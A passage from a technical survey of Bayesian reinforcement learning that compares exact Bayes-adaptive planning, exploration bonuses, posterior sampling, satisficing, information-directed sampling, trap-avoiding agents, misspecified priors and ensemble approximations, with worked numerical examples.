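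With Dirichlet beliefs, the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the planning horizon. Each action can lead to any of S states, and each outcome increases a different count, so looking t steps ahead along a single sequence of actions involves up to S^t combinations of state and belief. In the five-state chain, ten steps give up to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Many histories lead to the same counts and can be merged, but the chain has 50 counts, and an agent may need to look hundreds of steps ahead.

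*Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding the best policy over all beliefs for a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. The problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so an algorithm that solves it efficiently in general is unlikely to exist. According to *Learning is planning* (2012), finding actions whose value is within a fixed margin of the best is easier but still intractable.

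One exception is the bandit with independent arms and discounted rewards. The agent can calculate a number called the Gittins index for each arm from that arm's data alone, and the Bayes-optimal choice is the arm with the highest index. The method does not extend to MDPs with several states.

Sampling can also approximate the exact plan. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced BAMCP, which searches a tree of possible future histories before each real action. For each simulated run, it draws one hypothesis from the posterior and keeps it throughout. It then averages the rewards from all runs that passed through each branch.

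BAMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, because each simulated run reaches only the branches that its hypothesis allows. In the door example, only runs that drew the hypothesis that the door leads to 1 can reach the branch where the door has just given 1, so all later tries in that branch succeed, as they should. PSRL also keeps one hypothesis, but its plan depends on which one it drew, while actions in BAMCP's tree depend only on the history, which the real agent will also know. With enough simulated runs, BAMCP's plan converges to the Bayes-optimal one.

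Guez and colleagues allowed up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. In a deterministic problem with two loops, BAMCP earned 387.6, compared with 377 for posterior sampling, a figure they took from Strens. In a maze with 264 states, BAMCP earned 965 and the next best method earned 818. That method, a heuristic by Dearden and colleagues, adds an estimate of the value of information to each action's expected value. The comparison has no result for posterior sampling in the maze.

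### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

A cheaper compromise is to keep the mean model and pay the agent for trying things it knows little about. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, call their version the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). The agent freezes its belief and solves the mean model, as the mean planner does, but it adds to the reward of each action

β / (1 + n(s,a)).

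Here n(s,a) is the total count for that state and action, including the prior's pseudo-counts, and β sets the size of the bonus. Planning with this bonus takes no more computation than planning on the average model.

The bonus has this form because one more observation shifts the mean next-state probabilities of a Dirichlet belief by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so the value of what the agent could learn from an action shrinks at about that rate. Kolter and Ng prove that if β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, the modified model never gives a state a lower value than the Bayes-optimal plan does. Therefore, with high probability, BEB is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value at all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

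This guarantee is loose. For the five-state chain with H = 6 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 470,000 steps, and β would be 72. In Kolter and Ng's experiments on that chain, β = 2.5 worked best.

A count-based bonus also doesn't account for what the agent has already inferred. In the door example, with pseudo-counts close to zero and no bonus on the safe reward, the agent opens the door if 0.3 + β is more than 0.6. After one failure, it is certain that the door leads to 0, but the bonus is still β/2. With β = 1, this is less than 0.6 and the agent stops, as the exact planner would. With β = 2, the agent opens the useless door three times before it stops. With β below 0.3, it never opens the door.

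BEB may also never find the truly best policy. Kolter and Ng consider a bandit in which an unknown arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and a known arm always pays slightly less than 3/4. If the bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is at least a 15% chance that an unlucky run makes the unknown arm look worse even with its bonus. The agent then switches to the known arm and never returns, because it learns nothing more about the unknown one. They note that exact Bayesian planning has the same limitation. A bonus that shrinks as slowly as 1/√n allows guarantees relative to the true optimum, but the agent then explores much more.

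Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, change how the bonus enters the reward. Adding a bonus to an unreliable reward estimate leaves the error in the estimate untouched, so they replace part of the estimate instead:

reward = (1 − u) × estimated reward + u × E.

E measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the outcome of an action, for example by the spread of its beliefs about the mean reward and the next state. The weight u is E divided by its largest possible value. When the agent knows nothing about an action, u is 1 and the agent considers only its uncertainty, not the estimate. As it learns, u falls and the estimate gets more weight.

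In the door example, u starts at 1 and falls to 0 after one try, because the agent is then certain. If the scale of E is large enough for the agent to open the door, it opens a useless door exactly once. However, Ma and Lee warn that some priors make the agent certain too early. With a Normal-Gamma prior, for example, the estimated uncertainty depends partly on how much the observed rewards vary, and in a deterministic environment they don't vary.

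EUBRL's guarantee, unlike BEB's, is relative to the true optimum. For a broad class of priors, and in any discounted MDP, its regret after T steps is with high probability of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, the best possible long-run rate, plus a term that depends on T only through logarithms. The guarantee does not cover a prior that is wrong but highly certain. Ma and Lee construct a bandit in which such a prior leaves the agent with so little uncertainty that it is likely to keep choosing the worse arm forever.

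The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps on two small problems from Strens's paper. The best policy would earn about 3,680 on the chain and 400 on the loops.

| Method | Five-state chain (stochastic) | Two loops (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean planner | 3,078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

In the second problem, one loop gives twice as much reward as the other, and an agent that always takes the worse one scores 200. The mean planner scored 233, which suggests that it usually settled on the worse loop. Posterior sampling did much better there, but both bonus methods beat it on both problems. The posterior-sampling score for the loops matches the one in Strens's paper, so it probably does not come from a new run.

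Ma and Lee also tested the methods on Deep Sea, with 20 runs for each size. Posterior sampling scaled poorly even when the problem was deterministic. They suspect that it drew new models too often, so the problem may lie more in the schedule than in sampling itself. In a stochastic version, EUBRL with a prior that encouraged more exploration solved the task in every run.

### Learning in the limit

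Exact planning is the best use of a prior, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent eventually behaves well in its actual environment. Researchers have studied this question for very general environments, where the next outcome may depend on the whole history, not just the current state. The agent considers a countable list of such environments and gives each a positive prior probability.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on the list, the value of its policy from the present onwards approaches the best value it could still get. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) distinguish a strong version, in which the gap between these values goes to zero, from a weak version, in which only the gap's average over time does. Optimality "in mean" is an intermediate requirement that the expected gap goes to zero.

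Hutter conjectured that AIXI, his idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, was asymptotically optimal in the weak sense. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and published a further version in 2013 as *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. His result applies to any Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over a large enough class of environments.

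*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a short proof. In one environment, staying put gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Exploring at step t gives no reward for long enough to cover all but 1/t of the discounted future.

1. Suppose that the agent explored infinitely often. The real value of its policy at those moments would be at most 1/t, which approaches zero.
2. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate would also approach zero.
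3. But the agent can always stay put. If it gives this environment probability w, staying is worth at least 0.5w by its own estimate, and w never falls below its prior value because the environment is true and deterministic.
4. The estimate therefore can't approach zero, so the agent must stop exploring at some point.

A second environment is identical until the agent has stopped exploring, and after that it gives a reward of 1 for exploring. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it still doesn't explore and gets 0.5 forever when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

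Posterior sampling avoids this problem. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment on the list. Their agent acts on each hypothesis it draws for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. The hypothesis that the environment changed at some past step stays possible until the agent checks, so the agent still has a chance of drawing it. When it does, it explores for long enough to find out whether the change happened.

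Leike's thesis explains informally why this works in general. As in episodic MDPs, if the agent draws a hypothesis that overestimates the available reward, following its policy produces data that correct it. If a hypothesis underestimates the reward, following its policy may not reveal the error. But the agent sometimes draws the true hypothesis instead, and the higher rewards that follow are evidence against the pessimistic one. The formal proof uses a different argument, because in stochastic environments a disappointing result may be bad luck.

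The result holds only in mean because the agent never completely stops exploring. Leike and colleagues give an example in which it takes the same detour infinitely often, though less and less frequently, and loses reward each time, so the gap does not converge to zero. They left open whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in such environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents one, provided that the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead.

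Asymptotic optimality also does not count the reward an agent loses while learning, and an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because no better action is available. Leike and colleagues show that average regret per step goes to zero if the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions.

### A bandit that separates the two standards

Leike and colleagues also describe a bandit in which posterior sampling does far worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. Of n other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the good one. Every hypothesis includes an arm better than arm 1, so the sampler never pulls arm 1. It tries the others until it finds the good one, after about n/2 failures on average, and so loses about n/2 in reward over n periods. The Bayes-optimal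 policy pulls arm 1 throughout and loses only εn. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, these losses are about 50 and 1.

The sampler does better on the same bandit over a longer run. Suppose the exact planner discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per period. On a scale where always having the good arm is worth 1, searching for it is worth about 0.63 and pulling arm 1 is worth 0.99, so the planner pulls arm 1 forever. After a million periods the planner has lost 10,000, and the sampler has still lost only about 50.

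Orseau's theorem and the theorem for sampling are compatible because they concern different criteria. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises discounted reward from the first step, averaged over the prior. By that standard, pulling arm 1 is right, since the loss in the distant future hardly counts. Asymptotic optimality depends only on performance in the distant future, in each environment separately, so avoiding 50 early failures does not count towards it.

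If the planner weights all rewards equally over a known number of periods T, its regret is min(0.01T, 49.5), which has the same form as in the door example. It pulls arm 1 throughout if T is at most 4,950. For larger T, it searches from the first period, exactly as the sampler does.

A planner with a growing horizon can also avoid the good enough effect in ordinary MDPs. Leike reports a theorem by Hutter that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in finite MDPs where the agent can always return to any state, as long as its horizon keeps growing. Exploring such an MDP takes a roughly fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of the horizon. If the horizon is bounded, a bad prior can keep the agent from ever exploring.

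Posterior sampling can be combined with exact Bayesian planning. In general environments, a hypothesis may depend on the whole history, so the posterior average, recalculated after every observation, can itself be one of the hypotheses the sampler draws from. Its best policy is the Bayes-optimal one. Leike and colleagues point out that the prior can give this hypothesis almost all the weight, say 99%. Its predictions always match those of the whole mixture, so its weight never changes. The sampler then follows the Bayes-optimal policy in about 99% of its draws, and the remaining 1% keep it exploring. But following that policy requires the exact plan, which usually takes too much computation to find.

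## Where sampling does worse than averaging

PSRL only follows policies that are optimal under some hypothesis, and it chooses each policy with the posterior probability that the policy is best. This rule doesn't account for how much time the agent has left or how much reward a mistake would lose. When these matter, sampling can do far worse than the Bayes-optimal policy, and sometimes worse than planning on the average model.

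### Too little time

Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine with k arms while waiting for friends, who may arrive after any play. If the gambler expects many more than k plays, they should look for the best arm. With fewer than k plays, there isn't time to try every arm, and the gambler should stay with the best of the first few. Thompson sampling explores the same way however many plays the gambler expects.

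*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) gives an extreme example of this. Each of K arms has a fixed reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals it exactly. After t pulls, no algorithm has more than a t/K chance of having found the best arm. As K grows without limit, every draw from the posterior includes an untried arm that beats all the tried ones, so Thompson sampling never pulls the same arm twice and earns 0.5 per pull on average.

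The mean planner does better than posterior sampling. It values every untried arm at 0.5, so it keeps pulling the first arm whose reward is above 0.5. That arm's reward is 0.75 on average.

The repair is to look for an arm that is good enough. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. The agent picks a tolerance ε and defines its target as the first arm that pays at least 1 − ε. It then samples from its posterior for that arm instead of the best one. The search takes 1/ε pulls on average, however many arms there are. With a discount factor of α, the regret has two parts:

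- The search: each unsuccessful pull loses about 0.5, for a total of about 1/(2ε).
- The shortfall: the arm that the agent keeps pays about ε/2 less than the best, which costs ε/(2(1 − α)) in total.

The sum is smallest at ε = √(1 − α), where it equals 1/√(1 − α). The table gives the exact discounted regret for two values of α.

| Agent | Arm it keeps (α = 0.99) | Regret, α = 0.99 | Regret, α = 0.9999 |
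|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | None | 50 | 5,000 |
| Mean planner | First above 0.5 | 25.5 | 2,500 |
| Satisficing, ε = √(1 − α) | First above 0.9 | 9.13 | 99 |
| Bayes-optimal | First above 0.909 | 9.09 | 99 |

Russo and Van Roy attribute the improvement to how much the agent has to learn. Identifying the best of K arms takes ln K nats of information, which grows without limit as K increases. Identifying the first arm above 0.9 takes about 3.25 nats for any large K. Their general theorem bounds regret relative to the satisficing action (here, the first arm above 0.9) in terms of this amount of information and the regret the agent incurs per unit of information gained.

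The designer has to choose the target, which is harder when actions share features. In another of their examples, a website chooses among a huge number of advertisements. The revenue from each depends on known features, such as the product category, and on an individual effect specific to that advertisement. Their target is the first advertisement that has the best features and a large enough individual effect. Leaving out the individual effects would make the problem smaller, but Thompson sampling may then settle on a poor advertisement.

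### A six-digit lock

Satisficing also helps when the best gamble is different under each hypothesis. A comment on *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* describes a suitcase with a six-digit combination lock. On each turn, the agent either guesses the code or passes. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1 and passing earns 9.

With a million equally likely codes, a first guess earns 1.000009 on average, so the mean planner passes. The sampler draws one code and guesses it, because the guess would earn 10 if that code were correct. It guesses on every turn, because passing is not the best action under any hypothesis, even though it is always within 1 of the best.

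Guessing could still be better than passing over a very long run. The sampler makes about 500,000 wrong guesses on average, each earning 8 less than passing, and then gains 1 per turn from knowing the code, so it breaks even after about 4.5 million turns. The comment removes this long-run advantage with a variant in which an agent that passes can also test a code for free. The mean planner then acts optimally by passing until a test succeeds and using the code from then on. The sampler learns no faster and loses about 4 million units of reward along the way.

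The comment's remedy is to treat the code as random within a single hypothesis. The agent then has nothing to sample, and it passes until it knows the code. Even merging the codes in pairs is enough, because a guess then succeeds half the time under each hypothesis and earns 5.5 on average.

However, merging also removes exploration, so the sampler can get stuck as the mean planner does. A reply to the comment points out that the agent could maximise at one level and sample at another, but gives no rule for choosing the levels.

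### Information from an action that is never the best

Posterior sampling never looks behind the door before choosing, because looking is not optimal under any hypothesis. Russo and colleagues give a starker example. One of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the one that gives 1. There is also an action 0, which gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the action that gives 1. Taking action 0 once therefore reveals θ.

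Thompson sampling never takes action 0, because its reward is never more than 0.5. It tries the other actions one at a time, and with k = 100 it loses 49.5 in reward on average before it finds the good one. An agent that starts with action 0 loses 0.97 once. The mean planner also starts with action 0, but only by luck, because the informative action also has the highest average immediate reward (0.026, compared with 0.01 for each of the others).

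Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a method that weighs information explicitly. On each turn, the agent chooses its action probabilities to minimise

(expected regret of this turn)² / (expected information about which action is best).

In the example with 100 actions, action 0 has an expected regret of 0.974 and gives the full ln 100 = 4.6 nats of information, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 0.21. Any other action has an expected regret of 0.99 and gives 0.056 nats, for a ratio of 17.5. The agent chooses the action with the lowest ratio, so it takes action 0. By the same calculation, it looks behind the door when it can.

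This method doesn't fix the gambler's problem, because the ratio doesn't depend on the time remaining. If the agent can't look behind the door, the ratio is smallest when the agent opens the door with probability 0.4, while Thompson sampling opens it with probability 0.3. Both probabilities are the same in the last episode as in the first, even though the agent should take the safe reward in the last one.

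*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies a bandit in which the agent never observes its reward. Each arm gives an outcome of 0 or 1. For each arm, the agent doesn't know the probability of each outcome or the degree of a person's preference between them. The agent earns more when an arm's outcomes match the person's preference. It can ask the person about an arm, but each question lowers its reward by 1.

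Pulling an arm never has a negative expected reward, so asking is not the best action under any hypothesis, and Thompson sampling never asks. Without answers, it cannot tell which arm is better, so it picks arms uniformly at random forever. With 16 arms, the best one yields about 0.80 on average and a random one yields 0.50, so Thompson sampling loses about 0.30 per turn. The mean planner loses the same amount because it never asks either.

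Jeon and Van Roy prove that an agent that explores for a fixed time and then stops accumulates regret in proportion to time, because it always has some chance of having missed the best arm. In their simulations with 16 arms, regret still grew this way for agents that had tried each arm 100 or 500 times.

They prove that information-directed sampling's regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T turns, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 16 arms, this bound falls below Thompson sampling's loss only after about four trillion turns. The simulations give better evidence for the method because its regret grew roughly as √T over ten random problems. They did not include Thompson sampling, so the comparison with it rests on the proof and the calculation above.

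### Traps

In all of these examples, the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that an agent travels to work every day for 100 days, choosing each day between a road and a bridge. It always earns 0.9 for taking the road. It earns 1 for taking the bridge if the bridge is sound, but an unsound bridge collapses at the first crossing, and the agent earns nothing that day or afterwards.

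If the two possibilities are equally likely, the agent should take the road. The mean planner takes it and earns 90. Posterior sampling crosses the bridge as soon as it draws the hypothesis that the bridge is sound, usually within a day or two, and earns about 50 on average.

Averaging can also be too cautious. If the bridge has a 0.05 probability of being unsound, crossing from the first day earns 95 on average, and posterior sampling earns almost as much. In the mean model, every crossing has an independent 5% chance of causing a collapse, so the mean planner takes the road for 98 days, crosses only on the last two, and earns 90.1 on average.

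At 50-50 odds, even the Bayes-optimal policy earns only 90, while an agent that knew the state of the bridge would earn 95 on average. No algorithm can stop this regret from growing in proportion to time, as in the earlier choice between two states that the agent can never leave. A prior that contains traps can still be learnable if the agent has a safe way to study them, such as rolling a heavy stone across the bridge before using it. But PSRL would never give up reward to run such a test, just as it never gives up reward to look behind the door.

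Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment eventually either gets destroyed or loses the ability to be destroyed. They count the second outcome as incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot be destroyed could do very little. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

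The argument takes two steps:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some course of action exactly n times and then stops. Some computable environment has behaved just like the true one so far, but would give maximal reward forever after the next try. An agent that must be optimal in the limit in both environments can't stop trying, and this holds for every n.
2. If each try has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent, the chance that it survives n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

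Posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal only in the weaker, time-averaged sense. Either such an agent is destroyed or the share of time steps on which it could be destroyed falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues note that their result makes it seem reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring. Its failure to find the best policy counted against it in the theory of learning in the limit, but may also be what protects it from destruction.

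One proposed fix is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. When it isn't exploring, it maximises expected reward under its whole posterior, without sampling a hypothesis. Proofs show that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

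In a 10 × 10 grid world where entering a trap reduces reward by 30 units at every later step, the agent Mentee could defer to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, Thompson sampling and two other exploring agents, and it deferred on about 7% of steps. The other learners had no access to the mentor's knowledge, so the result shows the value of that knowledge more than a flaw peculiar to sampling. Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe, because it can still enter a trap when it is not exploring and its predictions are wrong.

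### Problems that explore by themselves

Sampling also helps little when an agent already learns what it needs to know from its ordinary actions. Russo and colleagues say that greedier algorithms usually do better in such problems, because they don't give up reward to explore.

When circumstances vary, an agent can learn about every option even if it always picks the one it thinks is best. Suppose a doctor chooses between treatments A and B, which benefit a patient by θ_A·x and θ_B·x. The doctor knows the patient's characteristic x, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, but not θ_A or θ_B. If the doctor thinks θ_A is larger, patients with positive x get A and patients with negative x get B. If the doctor thinks θ_B is larger, the groups swap. Either way, half of the patients get each treatment, and the doctor learns about both at the same rate.

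A sampling doctor therefore learns nothing extra but makes more mistakes. Suppose the posterior probability that θ_A is larger is 0.9. The greedy doctor chooses A and is wrong with probability 0.1. The sampling doctor is wrong whenever the draw ranks the treatments incorrectly, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. As evidence builds up, the sampling doctor's error rate approaches twice the greedy doctor's.

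A second case is the linear-quadratic problem from control engineering. The next state is a·x + b·u plus random noise, where x is the current state and u is the control, and the cost is quadratic in both. If a and b are known, the best control is u = −k·x for some constant k. A certainty-equivalent controller uses the k that would be best if its estimates of a and b were exact.

Learning is easier in this problem because noise keeps disturbing the system, which keeps producing informative data, and because the control cost is flat near the best k, so an error of size δ in the estimates adds only about δ² to the regret per step. However, with a fixed k, the data determine a − b·k but not a and b separately. Adding a little random noise to the control solves this. Noise with variance σ² adds about σ² to the regret per step, and after t steps it reduces the squared estimation error to about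 1/(σ²t). The sum is smallest when σ² = 1/√t, which makes the total regret over T steps proportional to √T.

Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that no algorithm can beat this rate. The same simple method also has the best possible dependence on the number of state and control variables, apart from logarithmic factors. Every random push is informative in this problem, unlike in the corridor with the door at its end, where random actions were hopeless because only one long sequence of them was informative.

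### When the prior is wrong

If the agent's prior doesn't match the distribution of environments, PSRL's guarantee no longer holds, and it may explore options that aren't worth exploring. In the original door example, suppose the agent believes the door leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, but only 1% of doors do. Over ten episodes, posterior sampling has an expected regret of 0.59, compared with 0.04 for the mean planner. The mean planner's expected regret remains lower for about 150 episodes.

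*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, by Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, bounds how much reward Thompson sampling loses in a bandit when its prior is wrong. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors assign to any event. Let B be the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two arms. Over H decisions, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most 2H²εB less than with the right one. For ten decisions, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2, while the largest possible loss is 10.

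At each decision, the two versions of the agent have a small chance of acting differently, so the chance that their histories ever diverge is at most 2Hε. The loss after they diverge can reach HB, which gives the factor H². Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, up to a constant, for the worst priors in problems with many more arms than decisions. A more optimistic variant, which draws k hypotheses and uses the most favourable one, can be k times as sensitive to the prior.

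Their bound does not cover the mean planner, whose choice can change when the prior shifts slightly. If the agent gives the door a 0.601 probability of being good, the mean planner opens it at once and loses an average of 0.24, but only in the first episode. At 0.599, it never opens the door and loses the same average amount in every episode.

A wrong prior sometimes helps the mean planner. In the recommendation test with 1,000 items, the uniform prior narrowed the greedy algorithm's gap to Thompson sampling. When Russo and colleagues retuned the optimistic algorithm for that prior, the best bonus was zero, apparently because the overrated items already supplied enough optimism.

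### A policy to deploy once

Sometimes the agent has to commit to one policy and can't learn afterwards. Exploration then has no benefit, and the agent should choose the policy with the highest expected value under the posterior. The best policy for one sampled hypothesis can have a much lower expected value.

After 100 tries of the door that opens at random 55% of the time, 16% of posterior draws still favour it over the safe reward of 0.6. A sampler that keeps learning would gradually correct this mistake, but a deployed policy doesn't change. Over 10,000 episodes, the deployed sampler has a 16% chance of losing about 500 in reward, while the mean planner takes the safe reward and loses nothing.

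Samples are still useful here if the agent averages over many of them. Valdettaro and Faisal do this in a step-by-step search for a better policy than the mean model's. Because the search can miss the best policy, they suggest comparing the posterior expected values of the policy it finds and the mean model's policy, then keeping the better one.

They also applied the method to hospital records of patients with sepsis, grouped into 752 states and 25 treatments, with a reward of 1 for survival. They compared their policy with the one that would be optimal if the observed frequencies were exact. Under a pessimistic prior that allowed only death and the next states seen in the data, their policy had a clearly higher expected survival rate. This rate is the model's estimate, not an outcome in real patients, and it depends heavily on the prior. Under a symmetric Dirichlet prior, the effects of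 treatment were still almost random in the posterior.

If the agent can experiment before it commits, it needs to choose its experiments well. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem. The agent may explore for as long as it likes, and only the policy that it finally recommends counts. In each episode, their algorithm, PIPS, does the following:

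1. It finds the optimal policy of the empirical model, which uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities.
2. It draws models from a widened posterior until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal. This model is the "challenger".
3. It adjusts its exploration towards the states and actions where the empirical model and the challenger differ most, and collects data there. Occasionally it explores at random states and actions instead, so that it doesn't overlook any.

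The agent stops when many consecutive draws contain no challenger. It then recommends the empirical model's policy, so it uses the samples only to guide exploration.

PSRL is poorly suited to this task because it tests a rival policy only with the posterior probability that the rival is best, so it gathers little evidence about unlikely rivals. PIPS, by contrast, searches for a rival in every episode.

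Kone and Jamieson prove that PIPS needs the smallest possible number of episodes as the permitted probability of error approaches zero. They give no such guarantee for moderate error rates. In experiments on three small problems, PIPS beat PSRL and two other algorithms by the widest margin in an environment designed to be hard for them. There, the best first action rarely leads to some states, while inferior first actions always lead to them. To learn what to do in those states, an agent should deliberately take the inferior actions, which PSRL rarely does.

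## Sampling from approximate posteriors

When the states fit in a small table, an agent can draw a model from the posterior with one line of code. The states of a robot arm described by 17 real numbers don't fit in such a table, and an agent that models the arm with a neural network can only approximate the posterior.

The mean planner needs only the posterior mean, but posterior sampling also needs the right spread, because it acts nearly greedily when the posterior is too narrow and nearly at random when it is too wide. Under the exact posterior, the sampler tries the door that has opened on 55 of 100 tries in about 16% of episodes. If an approximation has the right mean but half the standard deviation, the sampler tries the door in about 2% of episodes. With twice the standard deviation, it does so in about 31%. The mean planner takes the safe reward in all three cases.

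### Ensemble sampling

Xiuyuan Lu and Benjamin Van Roy introduced ensemble sampling in 2017. It replaces the posterior with a fixed number of fitted models, the members of the ensemble. The agent does the following:

1. For each member, it draws a starting value from the prior. This is the member's perturbed prior.
2. After each observation, it gives every member its own copy of the observation with fresh random noise added. The noise has the same variance as the noise in the observations, and the agent never changes it afterwards.
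3. It refits each member to that member's noisy data, with a penalty for moving away from the starting value.
4. At the start of each episode, it picks one member at random and follows that member's optimal policy until the episode ends.

In simple cases, this gives exact posterior draws. Suppose the agent wants to learn the mean reward θ of one action. Its prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observed reward y_i has noise of variance 1. A member with starting value θ₀ and added noise w_i minimises

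sum over i of (y_i + w_i − θ)² + (θ₀ − θ)²,

and the solution after n observations is

θ = (θ₀ + sum of (y_i + w_i)) / (n + 1).

Over the random choices of θ₀ and w_i, a member's estimate has a mean of (sum of y_i)/(n + 1) and a variance of (1 + n)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which are exactly the posterior mean and variance. For example, after rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the posterior has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A member with a starting value of −0.4 and noise of 0.3, −1.1 and 0.6 is fitted to 1.3, −1.1 and 2.6, so its estimate is (−0.4 + 1.3 − 1.1 + 2.6)/4 = 0.6.

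Both perturbations are necessary. With only the prior perturbed, the standard deviation between members would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. With only the data perturbed, it would be 0.43, which is close to 0.5, but an action the agent has never tried has no data to perturb. Every member would then give that action the same value, so the agent would have no reason to explore it.

For neural networks, the calculation is no longer exact. A common shortcut is the deep ensemble, which skips both perturbations and trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' disagreement comes from those weights and the randomness of training, and it isn't guaranteed to match the agent's uncertainty.

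### Averaging the members

If the agent averages the members instead of picking one, the result approaches the posterior mean as the number of members M grows. In the example above, the average has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.25/M. If the members are transition models, the average of their transition probabilities approaches P̄, and an agent that plans on P̄ is the mean planner. A planner that picks a new member at every simulated step, as the TS1 variant of PETS does, implicitly averages the members.

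Averaging other quantities gives different results. For example, suppose half of the members match each hypothesis in the corridor with swapped controls, where the exit is five steps away.

- Averaging the transition probabilities gives every plan a value of 1/32.
- Averaging each plan's value over the members gives the correct value of 0.5 for always pressing a. But the agent still picks the plan that looks best on average, so it takes a safe reward of 0.6 forever.
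- Averaging the members' policies gives an agent that presses a or b with equal probability at every step. It really does reach the exit only once in 32 attempts.

An agent that picks one member and keeps it for the episode does as well as PSRL in this corridor.

### Small ensembles

PSRL makes a new draw in every episode, so it eventually samples any hypothesis with positive probability, but ensemble sampling can only draw from its members. In the original door example, the door leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the safe reward is 0.6. If the agent draws the M members independently from this prior, the chance that the door leads to the reward in none of them is 0.7^M. When this happens, the agent takes the safe reward in every episode, so it collects no evidence about the door and never changes its members.

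| Members M | Chance that the agent never opens the door | Long-run loss per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.084 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.020 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.0034 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.0001 |

The mean planner loses 0.12 per episode, and PSRL's loss per episode goes to zero. With a single ensemble member, the agent acts greedily on one random guess. The number of members needed depends on how unlikely the important hypothesis is. If the good door had a probability of 0.001, an ensemble of 1,000 members would miss it 37% of the time.

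Lu and Van Roy's paper gives a regret bound for an ensemble of M members in bandits with A arms, where rewards are linear in unknown parameters with normal noise. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound after T steps is √T + T√(A/M). The second term grows in proportion to T, as a greedy agent's regret can, and quadrupling the ensemble only halves it. With ten arms and 10,000 steps, the ensemble would need 100,000 members to make the second term as small as the first. The failure probability in the door example falls much faster as the ensemble grows, so the bound is a poor guide to how large an ensemble an agent needs.

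### Continuous control

An alternative to an ensemble is to keep an exact posterior over a small part of the network. Fan and Ming (2021) did this for simulated robots in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling*. Their method, MPC-PSRL, fits one neural network to the transitions and another to the rewards. It treats each network's output as a weighted sum of fixed features from the last hidden layer. If the noise is normal, Bayes' rule then gives an exact normal posterior over the weights.

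At the start of each episode, the agent draws one set of weights for the transitions and one for the rewards. At every step, it searches for the best sequence of actions under these sampled models and takes the first action. After the episode, it retrains the networks, recomputes the features of all its past data and updates the posterior. The posterior covers only the last layer's weights, so a network with poor features can still make the agent too confident.

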